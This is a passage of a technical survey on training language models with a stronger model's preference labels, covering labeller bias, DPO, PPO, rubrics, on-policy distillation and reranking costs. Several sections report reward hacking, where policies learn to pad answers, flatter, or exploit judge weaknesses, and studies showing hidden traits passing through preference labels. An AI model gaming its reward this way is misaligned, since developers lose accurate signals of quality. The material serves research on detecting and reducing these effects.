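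Written instructions to the labeller don't reliably prevent the reward model from inheriting its biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma, which judged answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model rewarded it. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one had a separate weight for each of a list of named criteria, so the researchers could see the problem and force the weight on sycophancy to be zero or negative.

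Labellers also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models as judges and found a length bias in all but Skywork. Overall agreement with people can hide such differences, so it's worth testing a candidate labeller on pairs that differ mainly in length or tone before buying thousands of labels from it.

### The labeller's own style and circular judging

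Language models favour answers from related models as well as their own. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models in seven languages, most judges favoured answers from models related to them more than people and unrelated judges did. The comparison with unrelated judges is useful because a strong model's answers may be better.

A judge probably needs some clue to who wrote an answer in order to favour its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that different models had selected from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had chosen each set. Self-preference disappeared. When the researchers labelled sets of equal quality as the judge's own or another's, the labels alone changed the scores. Developers should therefore hide from the labeller which model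 wrote each answer, although the style of ordinary text may still reveal it.

A reward model can add its own bias to the labeller's. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favoured answers from the models they were initialised from, even when grouped by training data. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data also favoured Tülu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's did.

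All these biases can inflate the win rate when the labeller also judges the finished policy. A policy that learned only to pad its answers would beat the original about 60% of the time with Bharadwaj and colleagues' models as judges.

Switching to a newer judge from the labeller's company may not be enough to remove the bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a judge gives a policy inflated scores because the judge is related to the model that generated the policy's training data. A judge from another company removes this connection but can still have the same general bias towards long or flattering answers. Only human evaluation can show whether the policy has improved by human standards, and even a few hundred human comparisons are a useful check on a model judge's win rate.

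### Hidden traits in preference labels

Preference labels can also carry traits that have no visible connection to the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write lists of numbers. The judge was a second copy of the model, told that it loved a certain animal. For each prompt, the researchers labelled the list whose probability rose most under this instruction as preferred and the one whose probability rose least as rejected. They then trained the first copy on these pairs with DPO.

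When the judge's favourite animal was the lion, the trained model gave "lion" a higher probability than a control model did on 96% of 50 differently worded questions asking for its favourite animal. With the labels reversed, this fell to 4%. The results were similar for cats (80% and 2%), but the method failed for pandas (44% and 28%).

Developers usually collect labels by having a judge say in words which answer it prefers, but this result didn't come from such choices. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge compare two lists and name the one it preferred, the effect was weak and often went in the wrong direction.

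Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning with GRPO. Small policies wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge built from the same base model scored each output by the probability it assigned to it. In 17 of 46 usable experiments, the policy's preference shifted significantly towards the judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal the policy named seldom changed.

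Transfer depended most on the judge's model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from another model family or a larger model from either family, they detected no transfer in any experiment. Those judges' animal preferences still affected which strings they favoured, but those weren't the strings that would shift this policy's preference. This is reassuring for the method as developers normally use it, because a stronger labeller is usually a larger or unrelated model, but less so when a model labels answers for a copy of itself. When the judge was a copy of the policy, a preference for rude or harsh answers also reached the policy in some experiments. Neither study put a trained reward model between the judge and the policy, so it's unknown whether a hidden trait would survive that step.

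### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop training before performance starts to fall. Dubois and colleagues ran PPO for 390 steps, but its performance peaked after 40 to 80. A KL penalty seems to affect the gold reward in much the same way as stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. With either method, developers need independent judgements of several checkpoints, because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after performance peaks.

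**Reward model ensembles.** Developers can train several reward models and use their average score, or the lowest score to be more cautious. If five reward models make equally large errors with a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average error is 32% lower than a single model's. Even an unlimited number of models would lower it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which both found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, though the latter also found that they don't eliminate it. Averaging reward models trained on one labeller's preferences can't remove the biases they all inherit from it.

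Using several labellers is a better defence against one model's peculiarities. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026), which uses groups of language models to supply rewards, warns that trained policies still inherit the biases that all the judges share. It also notes that discarding answers on which judges disagree could remove cases where only one judge spotted a safety problem.

**Weight averaging** combines several reward models, fine-tuned from the same starting point, by averaging their weights rather than their scores. This produces a single network, so scoring takes no more compute than with one reward model, whereas an ensemble of five takes five times as much. Like an ensemble, weight averaging can only help with errors that differ between the reward models.

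**Relabelling fresh samples.** The policy's answers change during training. Relabelling addresses this directly by having the labeller judge the current answers and then retraining the reward model on those judgements. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k such rounds would add b d log k to the gold reward. In the example with b = 0.4, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 3.0. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Razin and colleagues measured the effect of a simpler version, in which training the reward model on the policy's own answers made it about seven points more accurate on them. Relabelling does not reduce labeller bias, since the same labeller supplies the new labels.

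To correct for length and style biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of preferring the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. This is a worthwhile improvement for a fix that takes little effort, though most of the disagreement remained.

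Correcting only for length may do less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO and similar methods. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

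## Using the stronger model without a separate reward model

Training a reward model adds a stage, and the reward model is usually less accurate than the stronger model whose labels it learns from. Developers can skip that stage by having the stronger model write answers for the policy to imitate, training the policy directly on the preference labels, or having the stronger model score answers while the policy trains.

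### Imitating the stronger model's answers

Many chat models of 2023 first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage brought large gains, but it also used a stronger model than the first. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether imitating GPT-4 would have worked just as well.

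Both versions used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the feedback version, a base model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. Each preference pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the policy. In the imitation version, the same base model learned from GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval.

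GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 for every base model except Llama 7B. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, its feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues mainly tested DPO, but an appendix repeats the experiment with a reward model and PPO on Mistral 7B. PPO raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points across five settings, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for imitating GPT-4. This is weak evidence against PPO. Sharma and colleagues suspect that PPO did poorly because they had only enough compute to train a small set of added weights. The reward model may also have been poorly suited to the task. It picked the preferred answer in 84% of held-out pairs, but every pair contained one answer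 from GPT-3.5 and one from the policy, so it could do well partly by recognising GPT-3.5's style, which is little help in ranking two answers from the same policy. With better-suited data, UltraLM-13B gained almost 17 points from PPO.

They explain the main result by arguing that feedback can only reinforce answers that appear in the preference pairs. They illustrate this with a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The weak policy's answers centre on the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's on the 80th. Even with 500,000 correctly labelled pairs, training on preferences between the weak policy's answers produced lower average quality than imitating the teacher, because the pairs contained too few good answers. A weaker KL penalty would let the policy move further, but into a range where the learned reward is less reliable.

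The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 68.5% on pairs containing Llama 7B's. Llama reached only 45.0% on its own pairs and 47.6% on Mistral's. Feedback therefore seems to help most when the base model is strong and the labeller is clearly better than the model that wrote the SFT answers. Feedback could also beat imitation if the policy sometimes gives better answers than the teacher typically does.

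All of these win rates come from one chat benchmark, with the labeller as judge. Sharma and colleagues point out that this should favour training on feedback, because the training labels and the test measured the same preferences. But it probably favours imitation too, since language models tend to rate their own style more highly and a policy that imitates GPT-4 writes like GPT-4. Human judgements would have helped to settle this.

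Imitation can also make a finished chat model worse. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model in the same series. Its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 51.3% to 32.6%, and it did worse on three tests of following instructions. Plain fine-tuning probably undid some of the small model's extensive post-training.

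Imitation is nevertheless a standard part of training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* describes data from other models as necessary for reaching the frontier, and says such data became reliable enough only with models of GPT-4's class. For a base model, imitating the strongest available model is a sensible first step, and a reward model should be judged by whether it improves on the result.

### Training on the labels with DPO

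DPO uses the same preference pairs as a reward model but trains the policy on them directly. It starts from the exact solution to PPO's objective, in which the ideal policy π* multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT model by e^(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy is therefore the ideal policy for some reward, and that reward depends on how much more likely the policy makes each answer than the SFT model does. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss. The loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x), which nobody can compute, cancels. If the labeller preferred A to B, what remains is

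loss = −log σ(β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))).

At the start of training, the policy equals the SFT model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes A ten times as likely as before and B half as likely. The gap is then 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, and the loss falls to 0.55. The loss would be the same if A became half as likely and B one-fortieth as likely, because it depends only on the ratio between the two changes. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely.

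DPO needs only two models in memory, the policy and the SFT model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. But DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers, while PPO uses scores for the policy's current answers.

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, with the same 13-billion-parameter starting policy and the same preference pairs for each.

| Preference data | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, truthfulness | PPO, truthfulness |
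|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| Anthropic's human labels | 57.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar (GPT-4 rankings) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The safety lead comes mostly from Chatbot Arena, whose votes damaged the DPO policy's safety more than the PPO policy's. More than half of the truthfulness deficit comes from Nectar, and PPO was ahead on UltraFeedback. PPO may have led on reasoning because its policies were much more likely to write out their steps.

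PPO's overall lead over DPO is small given how much more work PPO takes. The lead was largest on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, and even on UltraFeedback it was only 1.2 points. A developer who wants to improve one policy with one set of labels could reasonably start with DPO.

### Scoring answers during training

The labeller can also replace the reward model. In Lee and colleagues' version, called direct RLAIF, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The ten possible scores are averaged, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one. If the labeller gives 7 a 50% chance, 8 a 30% chance and 9 a 20% chance, the average is 7.7. This becomes a reward of 0.49 when the scale is changed to run from −1 to 1. Averaging can separate two answers that would both get a 7 if the labeller had to name a single score.

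The labeller in this experiment was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on the labeller's direct scores to the SFT model's 74% of the time. The figure was 68% for a policy trained with a reward model that learned from the same labeller's comparisons. When people compared the two policies' summaries, they preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat the SFT model 66% of the time, even though the labeller was the same model the policy had started from.

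Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct scoring did better. It avoids the errors that come from distilling the labeller into a reward model, and its scores don't become stale as the policy changes, because the labeller never depended on the policy's early answers. But the experiment also changed the labeller's task from comparing two answers to rating one. This labeller had a strong position bias when comparing answers, which can't affect a rating of a single answer, so part of the advantage may come from the change of task. Lee and colleagues used a small labeller to save compute, and the result might be different with a large one.

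Getting fresh scores requires calling the labeller for every answer in every run. A PPO run of a million answers needs a million ratings, and repeating it with a different KL penalty needs another million. Each batch also has to wait for the labeller, so a very large model is more practical for labelling preference data in advance than for scoring answers during training.

Falling prices have made direct scoring practical for small runs. In *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards for 50 training steps on about 320 prompts. It checked each answer against about seven criteria, at a total cost of about $12.

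### Rubrics and checklists

Much recent work on direct scoring gives the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had strong OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then used the criteria to score 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores with GRPO.

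The simplest score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one scores 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10 worked slightly better overall, perhaps because fixed weights don't suit every prompt.

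The table shows results on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, after training on 3,500 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
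| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Compared with plain rating, using a rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and using a rubric written from a reference answer raised it by 12. The strong model's rubrics were about as useful as human ones. However, HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the test closely matches the training method. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain over plain rating was only about 7%.

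This arrangement uses the strong model once per prompt and a cheap judge once per answer, and it needs only text from each. It also works alongside automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which rubrics penalise bad reasoning behind correct mathematical answers, and a study in which combining rubrics with verified rewards beat using either alone.

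*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared rubrics with a trained reward model, which Gunjal and colleagues didn't do. For each of 130,000 user instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read several answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and then wrote a checklist. It scored two answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy on every item, with small programs helping to check exact requirements such as keywords. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and trained the policy on them with DPO. They did the same with preferences from Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and from the 72-billion-parameter model without a checklist.

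| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Large model, plain rating | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Large model, checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The title is an overstatement. Checklists did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a model meets detailed requirements, but the reward model did best on the two tests of general chat. When the large model rated answers without a checklist, its preferences gave worse results than the reward model's on three of the four benchmarks, so a trained reward model can beat a larger model that has no clear criteria. The reward model, Skywork, wasn't trained on this large model's labels, though, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of distillation itself.

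Grading with the checklists was also slow, taking roughly four days on eight H100 GPUs, while the DPO training took about three hours. The grader scored each item 25 times. Using five scores instead cut the grading time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Reward models that reason

Developers can also keep a trained reward model but make it generative, so that it can learn from the stronger model's explanations as well as its preference labels.

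Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how much this helps. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges learned to output a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers then used each judge to train policies with GRPO and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the resulting policies.

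Judges with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well before they were used to train policies. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3. But as judged by gpt-oss-120b, policies trained against judges without reasoning improved at first and then got much worse, whatever the judge's size, while policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics from gpt-oss-120b prevented the decline.

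The judges seem to have needed access to the stronger model's reasoning. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to the same decline as judges that didn't reason. Agreement also rose with longer reasoning, from 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens to 89.3 with 982.

However, the policies with the highest scores had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of helping the user. GPT-4.1 also scored their answers highly on Arena-Hard, so the weaknesses weren't limited to one model. In this experiment, better distillation reduced the reward model's prediction errors but not gpt-oss-120b's own mistakes, which the policy could still exploit. Scoring answers directly with gpt-oss-120b wouldn't remove those mistakes either.

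Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for the judge and another 32 to train the policy. Training was about six times slower when the judge compared every answer with the others in its group instead of scoring answers one at a time.

The benefit may be small on narrower tasks. In *SHE* (2025), a study of relevance in online shopping searches, adding a standard reward model raised the main accuracy score from 77.04 to 77.31, and a generative one raised it to 77.66.

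### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gets a reward for every token without asking the stronger model for a verdict. The policy, usually called the student, writes an answer. The stronger model, or teacher, reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).

If the teacher gives a token a 40% chance and the student gave it 10%, the reward is log 4, or 1.39, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student gave it 50%, the reward is −3.91. The total reward per answer, averaged over the student's answers, is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so training moves the student toward the teacher on the kind of text the student writes. In ordinary imitation, the student trains only on the teacher's text and may not learn to recover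 from its own mistakes.

The formula is the same as PPO's KL penalty, with the teacher in place of the SFT model and no separate reward. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the method as a one-line change to many reinforcement learning programs. It takes little compute per answer, because the teacher processes the whole answer in a single pass and generates no text.

In one example, a student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were simple arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that led to the error but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. A standard reward model would give the whole answer one low score, without showing which part caused the error.

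The best-known results are in mathematics. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and with on-policy distillation, from similar starting points. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In Thinking Machines' own test, distillation took a model from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less compute than it would have needed, by their estimate, to reach 70% by imitating more of a stronger model's answers.

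Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, found a smaller advantage. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, a student with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 13.5% to about 27.5% with either distillation or GRPO on verified answers. A student with 4 billion parameters reached 34.6% with distillation and 35.8% with GRPO. However, distillation used one answer per prompt, while GRPO used eight. Combining the two methods did best, reaching 29.9% with the smaller student and 37.6% with the larger one. In this combination, the check on the final answer sets the average reward, and the teacher's probabilities determine each token's share of the credit.

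These experiments compare distillation with verified rewards, so they don't show whether distillation would beat a preference reward model on open-ended questions. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) come closer in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. They rewarded small policies for answers that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave high probability, using UltraFeedback's prompts without its labels. One 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the SFT model 61% of the time but beat a DPO version of the same model only 44% of the time. The paper calls this matching DPO, which is generous, since the SFT model already beat the DPO version 41% of the time.

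A teacher's probabilities also differ from its judgement of quality, so on-policy distillation will discourage a good answer that is unlike anything the teacher would write. Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the answer is likely under the teacher. This helps only if the teacher's probabilities are sensible on the student's text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers need to check this, since the student's output determines which text the teacher evaluates. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the method works only if the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already learned, so a higher benchmark score alone doesn't make a teacher suitable.

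The main practical obstacle to on-policy distillation is getting the stronger model's probabilities for text that another model wrote. Preference labels and rubrics need only text from the stronger model. Developers can get these probabilities from any model whose weights they can download, but not from a service that returns only text. The usual version of on-policy distillation also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, although Gorbett and Shirazi avoid this requirement by matching up characters.

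More detailed access to the teacher's probabilities can improve the results. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes three versions, which use these probabilities for the whole vocabulary, for the student's most likely tokens, or only for the token that the student chose. The third version needs the least computation and is the most common. In Chen and Pang's tests on the smaller student, it reached 24.8%, compared with 27.5% for the whole vocabulary. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the second version, with 16 tokens at each position.

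The method has spread quickly. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that sends each prompt to whichever of several teachers specialises in its subject. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) adds distillation to an open training program, where developers can use it alone or with PPO or GRPO. In November 2026, *Muted Distillation* (2026) applied the idea to agents that issue commands over many turns.

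### What a trained reward model still offers

A standard reward model takes little compute per score, while Liu and colleagues' best reasoning judge generated almost 1,000 tokens for each one. The difference matters little for a single short run, but more to a developer who wants to try several KL penalties or train several policies. The reward model saves less compute if the policies differ so much that it needs new training data.

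A reward model can also score answers to prompts that the stronger model never labelled. Imitation needs a new answer from the stronger model for each new prompt, DPO needs a new preference label, and a rubric-based judge needs a new rubric. On-policy distillation needs no labels, but the stronger model still has to process every answer. A developer with a large collection of user questions can run PPO on all of them using a reward model trained on labels for only a fraction of them, as long as the rest resemble the labelled ones.

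A reward model can also rerank answers after training. A DPO policy provides an implicit score that could be used instead, β log(π / π_ref), but calculating it takes a pass through both the policy and the SFT model, and each may be much larger than a reward model. The stronger model could rerank the answers itself, with or without a rubric, but a developer who can afford to call it for every query could often return its answer instead.

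## Which use gains most: direct comparisons and costs

Few experiments compare reranking, expert iteration and PPO using the same reward model. The most complete is AlpacaFarm, the 2023 simulation by Dubois and colleagues. PPO came first there by a small margin, but reranking came first with a different labeller and judge.

### AlpacaFarm

The policy was LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's first Llama models, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 10,000 example answers. This SFT model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions, and a labeller picked the better one. The reward model started as a copy of the SFT model and learned from those 10,000 pairs. Expert iteration and PPO used another 20,000 instructions, without labels, as prompts.

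Dubois and colleagues ran the whole process twice. In the simulated version, the noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators supplied the labels, and the same pool without the added noise judged the results. In the human version, crowdworkers did both. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
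| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The order is the same in both columns. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so with human judges PPO's 4.4-point lead over reranking is suggestive, while its 1.8-point lead in simulation could easily be chance. Most of the 1,024 samples were unnecessary. With human labels, best-of-16 had a win rate of 51%, and Dubois and colleagues found the best N was around 16.

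Expert iteration kept 5.2 points of reranking's 8.3-point gain in simulation, but only 1.4 points of its 6.4-point gain with human labels. It ran for a single round, so more rounds might have recovered some of the difference. Fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each labelled pair, without a reward model, did no better than the SFT model.

The methods with higher win rates also produced longer answers. With human labels, answers averaged 278 characters for the SFT model, 458 for expert iteration, 565 for best-of-16 and 624 to 683 for PPO around its peak. Some of PPO's lead may therefore reflect the crowdworkers' preference for length. The crowdworkers preferred PPO's answers to text-davinci-003's more often than they preferred ChatGPT's, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time on AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly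 different simulated judge, and the PPO policy won 44%.

### Policies trained on model labels and judged by people

The simulated labels were deliberately noisy and the human column used human labels, so neither column shows what a developer with a good labeller should expect. A smaller test comes closer, because people judged policies trained on both kinds of model labels.

| Policy | Win rate according to people |
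|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT model | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 43% |

PPO on clean GPT-4 labels gained about six points, a little over half of what PPO gained from human labels. The policy trained on noisy simulated labels gained nothing, although the simulated judges had rated it ten points above the SFT model. It had been trained on those same judges' preferences, so most or all of the apparent gain was of no value to people.

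The table has no row for reranking with a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, so it lacks the comparison with PPO that matters most for this method. AlpacaFarm made that comparison, but only with the GPT-4 prompt that produced the labels also serving as the judge. In that test, best-of-1,024 clearly beat PPO.

This reversal could come from GPT-4's more consistent labels or from using the labeller as the judge. The experiment can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show whether reranking is better with GPT-4's labels or GPT-4 is simply biased towards reranking.

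### How the judge changes the ranking

A recent experiment on images isolates the effect of the judge. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of improving Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open text-to-image model. One was reinforcement learning with an object detector as the reward, and the other was best-of-16 with a vision-language model choosing the image. People and two automatic judges then decided whether the same images, two for each of 398 prompts, matched their prompts.

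| Judge | Best-of-16 from the original model | One image after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% |

Human ratings put reinforcement learning 5.5 points ahead of reranking. The detector's ratings put it 10.8 points ahead, and the vision-language model's put it very slightly behind. Each automatic judge's ratings were biased towards the method that used a similar scorer. The detector rejected 21% of the correct reranked images but only 10% of the correct images from the trained model. The vision-language model accepted 35% of the wrong reranked images and 19% of the wrong images from the trained model. It made similar mistakes to the model that had picked the reranked images, so it often accepted errors that model had missed.

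The rewards here came from automatic checks, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about preference reward models. The warning about judges should still apply. When reranking and PPO use the same reward model, a judge that shares its errors can overrate the outputs of both, and there is no reason to expect it to overrate them equally.

The average also combined very different results for two kinds of prompt. On the 79 prompts that asked for an object in a particular position, such as a laptop to the left of a pizza, people put reinforcement learning 37 points ahead. On the other 319, reranking was two points ahead, well within the margin of error. The original model seldom drew the right layout, so there was often no good image among the 16 attempts for reranking to choose.

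Bhatnagar also tested using the same scorer for both reranking and training. For prompts about objects that the detector knew, the detector-based reward raised accuracy from 27% to 43% when it picked the best of 16 images, and to 55% when it was used for training. For prompts that asked for written text in the image, the scorer was a program that reads text. Picking the best of about six images from the original model worked as well as generating one image from the trained model. Reranking seems to need a more reliable scorer than training does to get the same benefit, at least on these tasks.

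### UltraFeedback's two results

Cui and colleagues used the same reward model, UltraRM, both to rerank UltraLM-13B's answers and to train UltraLM-13B with PPO. This is the most direct comparison of the two uses for a reward model trained on a stronger model's labels. The table compares the AlpacaEval win rates.

| Use of UltraRM | Temperature | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.0 | 76.5% | 91.5% | 15.0 points |
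| PPO | 0.7 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 5.6 points |

The starting points differ because the sampling temperatures do. Anyone who didn't plan to rerank would use the lower temperature, so 80.7% is the fairer starting point for both. Measured from there, reranking gained 10.8 points, about twice as much as PPO. (The 80.7% may itself be slightly off, since Cui and colleagues took baseline results from AlpacaEval's public leaderboard.)

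We can also compare the two methods by how many samples from the original model reranking needs to match one answer from the PPO policy. Best-of-2 reached 84.6%, so the number is somewhat more than two and fewer than 16.

AlpacaEval is probably the least favorable benchmark for PPO, because the original model already beat text-davinci-003 on four prompts out of five, which left little room for improvement. On the two benchmarks with a stronger opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo, PPO raised the win rate by 18 and 27 points, but Cui and colleagues did not test reranking on either. The PPO run was also short.

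This result agrees with the AlpacaFarm test that favoured reranking, but both have the same weakness, because GPT-4 was the main labeller as well as the judge. Ivison and colleagues, who relied partly on benchmarks with checkable answers, found that reranking gained more on mathematics and PPO more on chat. These experiments suggest that a good reward model makes reranking at N = 16 competitive with PPO, and that expert iteration usually trails both, but they don't show that either reranking or PPO is better in general.

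### What each use costs

Reranking and PPO require the same labels and reward model. PPO then requires a large amount of computation once, for training, while reranking requires extra computation for every query.

If generating answers were the only use of compute, UltraLM's PPO run of 40,960 answers would take as much compute as best-of-16's 15 extra answers per query after about 2,730 queries. For best-of-4, which generates three extra answers per query, the figure would be about 13,650 queries.

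Scoring and gradient updates move the break-even point. As a rough guide, generating an answer takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over it, and training on it takes about three times as much. In PPO, the policy generates each answer, and the reward model, the SFT model and the value model each read it, which makes four passes. The policy and the value model then train on it, which adds six. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra generations and 16 scores, or 31 passes per query. If all the models are the same size, the break-even point is therefore

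40,960 × 10 / 31 ≈ 13,200 queries.

If PPO goes over each batch four times instead of once, the figure rises to about 37,000. These estimates count only arithmetic, and real running times also depend on how efficiently the hardware generates text. A service with 1,000 queries a day would reach the first figure in two weeks. A researcher who only wants to test a reward model on AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions would fall far short of it, so reranking is the obvious choice for that job.

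It is optimistic, though, to assume that one PPO run will be enough. Dubois and colleagues had to tune the KL penalty separately for each kind of label, and the resulting values differed by a factor of ten. They also found that a common way of rescaling advantages made training unstable with small batches. Ten runs would raise the break-even point to about 132,000 queries, not counting anyone's time. PPO's four models also take up a lot of GPU memory (*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, 2025), while reranking needs only the policy and the reward model.

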